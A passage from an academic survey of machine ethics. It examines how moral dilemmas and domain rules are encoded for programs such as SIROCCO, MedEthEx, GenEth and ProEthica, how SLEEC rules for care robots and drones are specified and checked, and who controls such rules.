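The table is enough for a utilitarian who counts deaths. But it does not record how anyone dies, so a program that reads it cannot apply a ban on killing or the doctrine of double effect. Even Rautenbach and Keet's egoist needs facts that the table lacks. The egoist is a control system that acts on behalf of the railway company, and it switches tracks because five deaths would bring worse publicity than one and cost the company more profit.

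A second encoding lists the duties that each option satisfies or violates. W. D. Ross named seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. With a scale from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction, one might write:

| Duty | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | −2 | 0 |
| Do good | 2 | −2 |

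A program can multiply the score for each duty by a weight and add the results. If doing good has a weight of 1 and avoiding harm a weight of w, switching scores 2 − 2w and doing nothing scores −2, so switching wins if w is below 2. Entering zero in the table is a moral claim that letting five people die does not harm them. If the encoder enters −2 instead, switching wins whatever the weights are. The scale also ends at 2, so fifty deaths get the same score as five, and a utilitarian cannot recover the number of deaths from the score.

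The third encoding is a sequence of events:

```
      Switch                              Do nothing
t0    brakes fail, five people ahead      brakes fail, five people ahead
t1    system switches the track           system leaves the track alone
t2    train takes the side track          train stays on the main track
t3    train kills the worker              train kills the five
```

With causal links added, this can serve theories in which it matters how a death comes about. Rautenbach and Keet's divine command theory forbids switching because of the commandment against killing. They count only direct causes, though they note in a footnote that some philosophers think abstaining also kills. This assumption determines the verdict, because if abstaining counted as killing, both options would break the commandment. Their Kantian argument forbids switching on the grounds that switching uses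 the worker as a means, but in the sequence of events the worker's death is only a side effect.

The sequence still leaves out intentions, which the doctrine of double effect requires, and everything that happened before the brakes failed. If the company had promised the worker that no train would use the side track, Ross's duty to keep promises would apply, but a program that starts at t0 would not take the promise into account.

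| Theory | Outcomes | Duties | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes, if the encoder adds values |
| Ross's duties | No | Yes | Only with rules that connect events to duties |
| Ban on killing | No | Only if killing has its own row | Yes, with causal links |
| Double effect | No | No | Only with causal links, values and intentions |
| Virtue ethics | No | No | No, because it needs the agent's past behaviour |

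All three encodings also assume that each option has one certain result. *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, builds on a logic by John Horty in which an option is a set of possible futures, each with a utility. One option beats another only if every one of its futures is at least as good as every future of the other, and at least one is better. If the worker and the five each have some chance of jumping clear, the worst result of switching is one death and the best result of doing nothing is no deaths. Switching then no longer beats doing nothing, so the control system has no duty to switch. This is true even if the five have only a one-in-a-million chance of escaping, because the description contains no probabilities.

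### Engineering cases as sequences of events

Professional ethics boards have described and judged real cases for decades. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954. The board's seven members apply the society's code of ethics to particular situations, and its collection now contains more than 650 opinions. Bruce McLaren built SIROCCO, a program that helps engineers and students find the opinions and code provisions relevant to a new case.

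McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that the principles in a code of ethics, such as protecting the public, are difficult or impossible to define precisely enough for a program to deduce what they require. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* rejects first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there is", for the same reason. But when a board explains an opinion, it often links a principle to specific facts of the case. McLaren proposed that these links gradually define the principle by examples.

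To use SIROCCO, somebody transcribes a case into a restricted language of events and times. An invented case in a similar style could look like this:

```
1  Owner hires Engineer to inspect a block of flats
2  Engineer finds a dangerous crack                   after 1
3  Owner tells Engineer to keep the finding secret    after 2
4  Engineer tells nobody                              after 3

Protect public safety      violated     facts 2, 4
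Keep clients' secrets      satisfied    facts 1, 3, 4
```

The last two lines come from the board's opinion, so a new case does not have them yet. SIROCCO first looks for stored cases with similar events and then compares how the events are arranged. From the best matches, it suggests provisions and earlier cases that may be relevant, but it leaves the verdict to the user.

The order of events can matter morally. If the engineer warns the tenants before the owner asks for secrecy, the engineer has not defied an instruction. Transcribers may also describe the same story differently, so McLaren and Ashley (1999) built a web tool to make transcriptions more consistent and tested how much small variations in a description affected the first phase of retrieval.

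McLaren and Ashley (2000) report that they examined hundreds of opinions before forming the hypothesis about links. To test it, McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked the links between principles and facts, and with a program that searched the opinions' full text. SIROCCO was better than both at predicting which principles and cases were relevant. Board opinions therefore contain useful information about what a principle covers that a text search misses. But a system that learns which principles and cases are relevant from a board's citations will also learn the board's oversights.

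### A patient refuses treatment

MedEthEx, an advice program by Anderson and colleagues, goes further than SIROCCO by giving a verdict. It handles one dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program uses three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. If the treatment would prevent severe harm, trying again scores 2 for avoiding harm and accepting scores −2. For lesser harm the scores are 1 and −1, and if no harm is likely, both are 0. Scores for doing good follow the same pattern, based on how much the treatment would improve the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores 2 if the worker believes that the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 1 otherwise. A fully autonomous decision requires enough understanding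 and enough freedom from outside pressure, pain and passing fears. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases.

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. The numbers are the scores for accepting minus the scores for trying again.

| The patient refuses | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept |
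| Medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | 0 | −2 | 2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | 2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, because of depression | 0 | −4 | 2 | Try again |

The verdicts come from two medical ethicists' published views and from the project's own ethicist. Anderson and colleagues then used inductive logic programming, a method that looks for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The negative examples here are the same four cases with the two actions swapped. The program learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these lines is true of the differences between their scores:

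```
1   autonomy ≥ 3
2   harm ≥ −1  and  good ≥ −3  and  autonomy ≥ −1
3   harm ≥ 1   and  autonomy ≥ −2
4   good ≥ 3   and  autonomy ≥ −2
```

In words, the worker should accept any fully autonomous refusal, but should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to any harm or the loss of a large benefit.

Here is a new case. A patient with mild arthritis refuses a painkiller because of a false rumour. If the user treats relief from pain as a benefit, the scores are:

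| | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Try again | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Line 2 is true, so the worker should accept the refusal. But the user could also treat the pain as a harm that the painkiller would prevent:

| | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Try again minus accept | 2 | 0 | −2 |

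Now line 3 is true, and the worker should try again, even though the facts are the same in both versions. MedEthEx asks the user questions to guide the scoring. A well-chosen question could prevent this particular inconsistency, but whoever wrote it would then have decided the case.

The autonomy score matters even more. In seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, the verdict changes if the user marks the decision as fully autonomous.

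Anderson and colleagues argue that simple weights cannot express how the duties relate, and their own training cases support this. Let h, g and a be positive weights for harm, good and autonomy. The religious patient's case requires 3a to be greater than 4(h + g), while the cancer patient's case requires h + g to be greater than a. No such weights satisfy both conditions. But this conflict arises only because the encoders scored a fully autonomous decision so close to a partly autonomous one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of 11 for harm, 6 for good and 10 for autonomy would reproduce the learned rule's verdict in all 18 cases.

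The four training cases were enough to produce a rule for the other 14, but the study did not have outside ethicists judge those 14. A later project included such a test.

### Learning from other dilemmas

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma with two options. The program starts without a list of duties. An ethicist enters cases, names the relevant features and says which action is better, and the program builds its duties and scales from these answers.

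One domain is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. In the second, the driver weaves in and out of the lane on an empty road, and the car should take over. These are the better action's scores minus the worse action's, with the reversed versions as negative examples:

```
                   avoid collision   stay in lane   autonomy
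Lane change               0               0             2
  reversed                0               0            −2
Weaving                   0               2            −2
  reversed                0              −2             2
```

The program learns a rule in four steps:

1. It starts with a rule that accepts everything, in which every difference must be at least −2.
2. It raises the minimum for autonomy to −1, which excludes the reversed lane change.
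3. It raises the minimum for staying in lane to −1, which excludes the reversed weaving case.
4. The rule now wrongly rejects the weaving case itself, so the program adds an alternative that accepts any action with a difference of at least 1 for staying in lane.

After six driving cases, the rule has five alternatives. According to one, an action is preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better, and according to another, if it protects people from harm better. These two conflict when, for example, a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child and the car could steer back. Steering back keeps the car in its lane better and leaving the driver alone protects the child better, so the program ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson say that the rule does not cover everything and that more cases would refine it. If an ethicist entered the swerving case, the program would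 have to restrict the alternative about lanes. Until then, the rule is consistent only for the cases it has learned from.

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatments, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and on every question a majority agreed with it. Refused treatments caused the most disagreement. One ethicist had worked on the project and agreed with every answer. The other four agreed on 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were training cases, so the test partly measures whether other ethicists share the original ethicist's views, and only partly whether the rule works for new cases.

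### Decision trees and benchmark dilemmas

Diagrams can be closer to finished software. Oliver Bendel proposed annotated decision trees for machines with narrow jobs, in which the designer writes the moral reason for a branch next to it. One of Bendel's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. A simplified, invented tree for such a robot could be:

```
Is there something small ahead?
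├─ no:   keep cleaning
└─ yes:  Is it an insect?          Reason: insects may be able to suffer
         ├─ no:   keep cleaning
         └─ yes:  Is it a ladybird?    Reason: ladybirds are useful
                  ├─ no:   keep cleaning
                  └─ yes:  stop
```

A programmer can turn each question into an if-statement almost word for word. The annotations help people find mistakes in the moral reasoning. In this tree, for example, the reason about suffering also applies to ants, yet the robot vacuums them up, so the designer has to spare all insects or drop that reason. A tree works well when a machine faces a few predictable situations, but nothing about a case can affect the result except the answers to the tree's questions.

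To compare programs, researchers need cases that every program can use. In 2018 Bjørgen and colleagues argued that some ethical dilemmas could serve as benchmarks for machines, and presented a prototype of an open collection of such dilemmas.

People discuss dilemmas because they disagree about them, so it is unclear what the correct answers in such a benchmark would be. A researcher could use a particular group's verdicts. In the list by Zhong and colleagues, three works take their example cases from experts and nine from surveys of the general public. Or the researcher could record what each theory permits and test only whether a program applies its own theory correctly. This is less ambitious, but it does not require deciding which theory is true.

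A benchmark that stores cases as tables of outcomes cannot test double effect. If it stores them as prose, each research team has to encode the dilemmas itself, and two teams could get different results from the same program because they encoded a case differently.

### Choosing what is relevant

Whatever the format, someone must decide which facts to leave out. Most people encoding the trolley problem omit the worker's name and the colour of the train. They could also omit the company's promise to the worker, although it might change the verdict. Telling which facts matter already takes a good deal of moral knowledge, so critics can argue that the person encoding the case makes the difficult judgement and leaves the program only the easy part. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* connects machine ethics with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. In its broad form,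 the problem is how a program can work out which of countless facts matter to its task.

METHAD, another medical advice program, takes its features from the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, autonomy and justice. One reason, according to *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, is that these principles provide factors that are common to different types of case and easy to turn into machine-readable values. METHAD represents the factors as points in a graph, with causal connections between them. Someone with another moral theory would choose other factors. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have a single duty, to achieve enough expected welfare. On that view, a case description needs welfare and probabilities, and a separate score for autonomy would be a mistake.

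Anderson and Anderson's partial answer is that cases can expose a missing feature. Suppose two drivers exceed the speed limit by the same amount, and the ethicist wants the car to slow down the first but not the second. If the only features are speed and autonomy, the cases are identical, so the verdicts contradict each other. GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist explains that the second driver is taking a passenger to hospital. The program then adds protection from harm to its features.

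People can discover a missing feature only when somebody enters two cases that differ in that feature and gives them different verdicts. If every test case involved a driver alone in the car, nobody would notice that passengers matter. The ethicist may also name the wrong feature. If the ethicist added "the destination is a hospital", the car would let a doctor speed to a routine shift.

In SIROCCO, the board's opinions determine which facts are relevant to which principle, so the program does not need a fixed list of moral features. But its language has a limited vocabulary, and a transcriber still has to choose which events to write down.

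Another reply is that encoding at least makes these judgements easy to locate, as Bonnemains and colleagues argued about the drone. Anderson and Anderson say their program shows whether ethicists disagree about the features, their degrees or their relative importance. In the arthritis case, two advisers who gave opposite advice could discover that one had listed pain as a harm and the other its relief as a benefit. This is a good reason to use such programs for advice, but it helps less with a machine that has to describe the situation itself and act within seconds.

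### Language models as encoders

Language models can now do much of the transcription. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, use one to turn NSPE opinions into structured cases, partly following McLaren's approach. A formal vocabulary defines nine kinds of component and limits what the model may enter. The system goes through each text three times, and a person reviews the results after each pass. For one case about an engineer's use of AI, the output was:

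| Pass | Items | Changes by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 4 roles, 16 states, 29 resources | Edited 2 definitions, approved 1 new class |
| Norms | 18 principles, 18 obligations, 18 constraints, 20 capabilities | Edited 3 definitions, approved 2 new classes |
| Time | 3 events, 7 actions, 12 time relations, 6 causal chains | Adjusted 1 causal chain |

The reviewer made six corrections to 151 entries, or about 4%. Rauch and Weber do not report an error rate for extraction, and this figure is not one, because nobody counted the mistakes the reviewer overlooked or the facts the model left out.

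Two of their sample entries suggest what such a count might find. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) appears to describe the same case. A client hires Engineer A to write a report and prepare design documents, and the question is what an engineer who uses an AI tool for this work ought to do. The extracted events include "Client requests AI design", which seems to make the client responsible for the engineer's choice. Another entry is a causal chain from lacking competence to violating an obligation. Whether someone violated an obligation is a moral judgement, so a program that treats this chain as a causal fact has received part of the verdict as input.

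The task was also easier than describing a new situation. The text included the board's analysis and conclusions as well as the facts, so the board had already picked out much of what was relevant. An engineer who asks for advice before acting has no board opinion to give the model.

There is more evidence about how well the extracted cases help people find precedents. Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested this on 119 cases. Their structured methods found the board's cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and did better than a method that compared whole sections of text by numerical similarity. Random selection is a low standard. If a case cites three of the other 118, a random list of ten contains on average about 0.25 of them, so a list from the structured methods would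 contain between about 0.8 and 2.

*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) also reports that evaluators with engineering training found each of the system's five kinds of analysis helpful. This supports using the system as an aid to professionals, which is how *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) presents it. The finding does not show whether the extracted descriptions are complete. A reviewer can spot a wrong entry by reading the list, but to find a missing one, they must reread the original text and decide for themselves what matters.

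## Domain rules in a language close to English

People can agree on how a machine with one job should behave in particular situations, and write rules for those situations, without a complete moral theory. The builders of a drone that fights warehouse fires, for example, have to decide what it does when somebody walks into view while its camera is running.

The most developed version of this approach uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. The care robot's keyword rule about waking a patient was written in this style. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* explains that such rules determine how a system responds to conditions it meets while running, but not its overall goals.

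### From principles to one robot's curtains

The method for finding the rules comes from Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Their example is a robot that helps someone at home to get dressed. A group of users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others works through five stages:

1. **Choose the principles.** The starting list is Ross's seven prima facie duties, with additions from law, medical ethics, professional codes and local culture. Nobody ranks the principles in advance.
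2. **Connect them to what the robot can do.** The group picks a proxy for each principle, something concrete enough to act on. Assent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can obtain it through voice recognition. The group then writes simple first rules, such as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them".
3. **Look for concerns.** Open curtains might expose somebody who is half dressed.
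4. **Resolve conflicts.** The group decides which principle matters more in this situation and adds an "unless" clause.
5. **Label the rule, rate its impact and check it again.** If the new version raises a new concern, the group goes back to stage 3.

The curtain rule went through this process twice. Under the first exception, the robot keeps the curtains closed if the user is undressed, and explains why. This protected privacy but overrode the user's wishes, and a refusal might upset some people badly. So under the second exception, the robot opens the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues mention that the rule could also have an exception for night-time, when the lights are off and nobody can see in.

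Fixing one concern can create another. The second exception led to a further rule because a robot that detects distress from a face or voice may have a legal duty to tell the user about it. If the robot cannot recognise distress, the group cannot write the second exception, and an upset user's curtains stay closed unless the engineers add the missing sensor.

Townsend and colleagues do not claim that rules about privacy capture everything that respect for privacy involves. They also accept that nobody can list every exception, which was McDowell's argument against codifying virtue. They consider a rule finished when further refinement no longer seems relevant, and the group can reopen it when it learns something new. This is a sensible way to maintain rules, but a robot that meets an unforeseen case when nobody is available to revise the rule will apply it as it stands.

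### Events, measures and five keywords

The language for these rules comes from *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). A file begins by defining the events and measures that its rules use. The drone's events include an operator starting its camera and the drone sounding its alarm. A measure is a value that the machine can read at any time. It can be yes or no, a number, or a point on a scale, such as light, moderate or strong wind. The file can also define constants, such as a deadline that the owner sets when the drone goes into service.

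The rules then combine these with five main keywords:

| Keyword | Function | Example from the drone |
|---|---|---|
| when | Gives the event that triggers the rule, and any conditions | The camera starts and a person is nearby |
| then | Gives the required response | Sound the alarm |
| within | Sets a time limit | 2 seconds |
| otherwise | Gives a substitute if the time runs out | Go home |
| unless | Gives a condition that cancels or replaces the response | The air is hotter than 35 °C |

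A response can also ban an action, but the ban must have a time limit, or the action would be disabled permanently. For example, after sounding its alarm, the drone must not go home for five minutes, because the operators may be standing there.

The dressing robot's curtain rule looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

```
when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds
  unless underdressed then Refuse within 30 seconds
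  unless distress > medium then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds
```

"Highly distressed" has become a point on a scale, and the response is now only a refusal, without the robot's explanation. The language does not allow two events in one response, so the writer could not simply require the robot to refuse and explain.

### One drone rule, two meanings

A rule with several "unless" clauses is easy to read and surprisingly easy to misread. This is the drone's Rule4:

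```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

By default, the drone sounds its alarm when the camera starts. If somebody is nearby, it goes home instead, to avoid sounding the alarm at a person who is probably a firefighter. The last clause, for temperatures above 35 °C, specifies no response, so the drone may film without restrictions. Getir Yaman and colleagues treat such a temperature as a sign of fire, which outweighs the concern about filming a bystander.

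Their software checks the last clause first. Calinescu and colleagues give the general principle that the outermost true "unless" condition determines the response, and that if its clause has no response, the rule does not apply.

Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2026), in *SLEECinFRET*, use a different translation. They turn a rule with two "unless" clauses into three separate requirements, and the second exception matters only if the first one applies. With Rule4, the two methods give these results:

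| Person nearby | Above 35 °C | Getir Yaman and colleagues | Mirani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The third row differs because the two methods put the brackets in different places:

```
(SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome) unless temperature > 35
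SoundAlarm unless personNearby then (GoHome unless temperature > 35)
```

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) uses the second grouping and mentions the first in a footnote as a possible alternative. In its running example, the curtain rule, the grouping doesn't affect whether the robot opens the curtains. Either way, the robot opens them if the user is dressed, and the user's distress matters only if they are undressed. A team that tested a tool only on this example would not notice the ambiguity. Writers can avoid it in Getir Yaman and colleagues' language by adding curly brackets.

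One of the dressing robot's rules shows how much can depend on such details. In slightly shortened form:

```
when UserFallen then CallSupport within 1 minute
  unless not assent
  unless emergency
```

According to the article's explanation, the robot must call support after a fall, but it needs the user's assent if the case is not an emergency. A reader would conclude that the robot must call in an emergency whether or not the user agrees. But the last clause has no response, so under the language's own definition an emergency cancels the rule, and the robot has no duty to call anyone. The other grouping does not help a user who refuses assent in an emergency, because there too the rule requires nothing. To get the intended result, the writer has to repeat the response:

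```
  unless emergency then CallSupport within 1 minute
```

In this language, an exception to an exception brings back the original rule only if the writer says so, whereas in ordinary English it does so automatically.

The duties in these rules also change abruptly at thresholds. With a person nearby, the drone must go home at 35 °C but may film freely at 36 °C. Assadi and Inverardi instead represent SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a condition can be partly true, so a borderline temperature need not switch a duty completely on or off.

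### What five experts wrote

Getir Yaman and colleagues tried out the language with five experts, whose fields included ethics, law, psychology and engineering. The experts wrote rules for the drone and the dressing robot, first alone and then together. They were free to imagine extra capabilities, so many of their rules did not apply to the actual designs. The researchers added some rules of their own, and software compared the rules in pairs.

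| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that every conflict and redundancy was real. The conflicts for the dressing robot arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability.

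Other conflicts depend on timing. Suppose one rule requires the drone to go home within a minute when its battery is critical and the air is cool, and another forbids it to go home for five minutes after an alarm. The software found this sequence:

```
 0 s   battery critical, 20 °C     the drone must go home by 60 s
13 s   alarm sounds                the drone may not go home until 313 s
60 s   no permitted way to continue
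```

Few people would notice this by reading the two rules side by side. The drone could have avoided the dead end by leaving immediately, but the software reports a conflict if any sequence of events leads to one.

The software does not report a conflict between two rules that only have opposite aims. Another drone rule requires an alarm within two seconds if the camera starts near a person, to warn them that the drone is recording. Rule4 sends the drone home in the same situation so that the person doesn't have to hear an alarm. The software treats these rules as compatible because the drone can obey both by setting off for home and then sounding the alarm within the two seconds, even though the person still hears the alarm that Rule4 was meant to prevent.

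Each design broke one rule. The drone went home when its battery was critical, even when a person was nearby in great heat and the rule required an alarm first. The dressing robot's problem arose when a fall coincided with an abandoned dressing. Its design allowed one minute to call support after a fall, but another rule gave the user two minutes to agree to try again after an abandoned dressing, and blocked the call until then. An expert proposed relaxing the design's one-minute deadline. That would solve the problem in the design, but the rule about falls also sets a one-minute limit, so a later call would break it.

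Repairs can have moral side effects of this kind even when they work. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home robot with these two rules:

- If the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within two minutes.
- If the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

If the smoke alarm goes off one minute after a fall, the robot must call for help by the third minute but may not call until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict. But then the robot may call against the user's wishes once a minute has passed after any fall, even without a fire. An exception for smoke would still respect the user's refusal in every other case.

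The experts found the language intuitive but had to change some of their rules to fit it. They could not write a permanent ban or require two actions together. They also had to replace phrases like "in a few minutes" with exact times. Like the care robot's thresholds, these times are moral choices, so the experts should not leave them to whoever types in the rule.

### A window in frost

Mirani and colleagues built their tool as an extension of FRET, a NASA program for managing the requirements of safety-critical systems. Their example is a nursing-home robot that opens windows. The home's general rule is that nobody can oblige the robot to open a window when it is freezing outside. Under a separate SLEEC rule, the robot opens the window if the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must not.

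The tool splits the SLEEC rule into two requirements. With shorter names and the general rule first, the result is:

```
G   whenever freezing             satisfy  !open_window
1   whenever asks & !undressed    satisfy  open_window
2   whenever asks & undressed     satisfy  do_not_open_window
```

The sign "!" means "not". The analysis by Mirani and colleagues returned a counterexample in which a user asks for the window to be opened while it is freezing. If that user is dressed, G and requirement 1 cannot both hold.

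The three requirements are nevertheless consistent, meaning that they can all be true together, as they are on any warm day. But the robot's designers need the requirements to meet a stronger condition, which is to be realisable, meaning that some program could satisfy them whatever the surroundings do. No program can satisfy these three, because the robot controls neither the weather nor what people ask for. A check for consistency alone would have missed this problem, which would have appeared in the first cold week.

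The SLEEC rule was repaired by adding a condition, so that the rule applies only if the user asks and it is not freezing. This made the rules realisable. FRET also generated 13 tests for the example, each a sequence of events that satisfies or violates the requirements.

The tests come from the encoded requirements, so they cannot reveal whether the encoding matches the home's rule. Under the prose rule, there is no obligation to open the window in frost. If "open_window" stands for the action, G forbids opening it. A robot following the prose rule could therefore air the room if a pan burned during a frost, but this reading of G would prohibit that.

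G is correct if "open_window" stands for an obligation, because G then means only that the obligation is absent. Troquard and colleagues use variables this way, with one for an obligation to open the curtains and another for an obligation to keep them closed. Mirani and colleagues introduced "do_not_open_window" precisely to distinguish a duty not to open the window from the lack of a duty to open it. But the software treats both names only as variables that are true or false, and their meaning depends on what a programmer later connects them to.

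The requirements also don't connect the two variables to each other. If an undressed user asks on a warm day, a program can set both to true and still satisfy all three requirements. It would then have a duty to open the window and a duty not to, or, on the other reading, it would open the window while reporting that it had not. Somebody has to add a requirement that the two variables are never both true. The logic of Troquard and colleagues has the same gap, since it doesn't rule out being obliged both to open the curtains and to keep them closed.

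The repair has a side effect as well. The new condition applies to the whole SLEEC rule, so in frost it switches off requirement 2 along with requirement 1. If G merely removes an obligation, nothing then forbids the robot to open the window on an undressed user in freezing weather. It would be safer to change only the first requirement:

```
1   whenever asks & !undressed & !freezing    satisfy  open_window
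2   whenever asks & undressed                 satisfy  do_not_open_window
```

### Priorities instead of exceptions

People write each exception in a SLEEC rule by hand. In *Formal Raising*, a paper by Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, the exceptions follow from a ranking of ethical properties instead. Their C program lists these properties in a table, each with a priority and a test for whether an action violates it. The example table gives protection of life a priority of 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40.

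To compare two actions, the program counts the violations at each level, starting from the top. The first level at which the counts differ decides. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is:

| | Tell the truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Life (100) | Violated | Satisfied |
| Truthfulness (50) | Satisfied | Violated |

The program chooses the lie because the actions already differ at level 100. The rules don't need an exception such as "do not lie, unless a life is at stake", and the program still records that the lie violates truthfulness. This is an advantage over an "unless" clause, under which the lie would not count as a violation.

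The table can also mark a property as strict. An action that violates a strict property ranks below any action that does not, whatever else either violates. If every option violates a strict property, the program reports that no option is admissible. It also reports a tie when two actions have the same violations at every level, so that a person can decide or add another property. By contrast, a SLEEC rule with no applicable response imposes nothing, and an observer cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate.

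The ranking is simple to inspect but gives some bad results. The tests return only yes or no, so they ignore how many people an action endangers. If telling the truth would endanger a hundred people and lying would endanger one, each action counts as one violation of protection of life. If the actions otherwise differ only in truthfulness, the program tells the truth and endangers the hundred. In the example table, non-discrimination is strict and protection of life is not, so the program would let someone die rather than make any discriminatory choice.

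A fixed ranking also cannot easily reproduce the curtain rule. If opening the curtains on an undressed user violates privacy and refusing violates autonomy, autonomy takes priority, 70 to 40, and the robot always opens them. Under the SLEEC rule, privacy takes priority unless the user is highly distressed. A modeller could get the same result by classing severe distress as serious harm and ranking privacy between harm and autonomy, but the new ranking would apply to every other decision too. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a single order may be too rigid and suggest priorities that depend on context.

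Their larger aim is to use such properties while an AI system is learning, for instance by turning the program's verdicts into training examples. So far the C program only compares actions that somebody has described. Whoever writes the description decides, for example, whether a sentence counts as manipulation, and the program cannot check that decision.

### Who has power over the rules

Critics of formal ethics have a political objection to all of these methods. They start from Jürgen Habermas's account of fair moral discussion, in which everyone affected can take part on equal terms, people try to understand one another's situation, and the better argument wins regardless of who makes it. A formal language makes this harder in several ways:

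- People who cannot read the notation cannot challenge what it contains, and may defer to those who can.
- A company that controls both the machines and the code can settle a moral question before the public has discussed it, and keep the answer as a trade secret.
- One software update can put the same rule into a million machines, together with whatever the notation was unable to express.
- People who follow a machine's verdicts may learn that an act is wrong without understanding why, and on this view moral progress depends on understanding.

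The critics still accept that engineers may formally encode a norm that people have agreed on through open debate, as long as the norm stays open to challenge.

SLEEC rules address the first point better than most formalisms. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design the syntax, and they strongly preferred it to if-then-else because they found it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. An ethicist who cannot check deontic logic can still read the curtain rule and object to it.

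But a person can read a rule without knowing what the software will do with it. The rule about falls lapses in an emergency, though its wording suggests that it protects people. To see this, a reader has to know how the language treats an "unless" clause with no response, and the full definition is in a process algebra, a mathematical notation for interacting systems. People who understand that definition therefore still have an advantage. A tool could easily reduce it by printing a table of every combination of conditions, as for Rule4, since a carer can check a four-row table without knowing any logic.

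The people who helped with the design were also mostly professionals. The five experts in the case studies included no care-home residents or home carers. Townsend and colleagues want users, advocacy groups and members of the public to take part. Calinescu and colleagues report that potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define the tasks of the team's robot, but this work did not cover the wording of its rules. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and colleagues, 2026) offers researchers and engineers a tutorial on the whole process.

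A readable syntax does even less to settle who controls the rules. Somebody chooses who joins the group, what the sensors measure, where "medium" distress ends, and whose view prevails if the group cannot agree. After the robot is sold, somebody decides whether to change the rules and whether to publish them. Townsend and colleagues argue that consultation gives the rules legitimacy even where disagreement remains. This is plausible only if the people consulted can change the outcome, and the language does not guarantee that they can.

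The objection is weaker as an argument against writing rules down at all. Without a written rule, a dressing robot still opens the curtains or keeps them closed, but the reason may be a programmer's unrecorded decision or a pattern in training data. Residents would find either harder to challenge than three lines of near-English. They also need access to the rules, a table showing what the rules require in each situation, and a say in changing them.

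## How a formalisation is checked

Software can find conflicts between SLEEC rules and show that a set of rules is not realisable, but rules can pass both checks without meaning what their writers intended. The same is true of a formalised moral theory, so anyone who checks one has three separate questions to answer:

| Question | Usual method | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal theory consistent? | A model finder | All the axioms can be true together |
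| Does the program obey the formal theory? | Model checking, or a proof about the program | The program's choices match the theory in every case covered |
| Does the formal theory say what the original says? | Comparison with agreed cases, then revision | The two agree in the cases compared |

### A deontic logic inside a proof assistant

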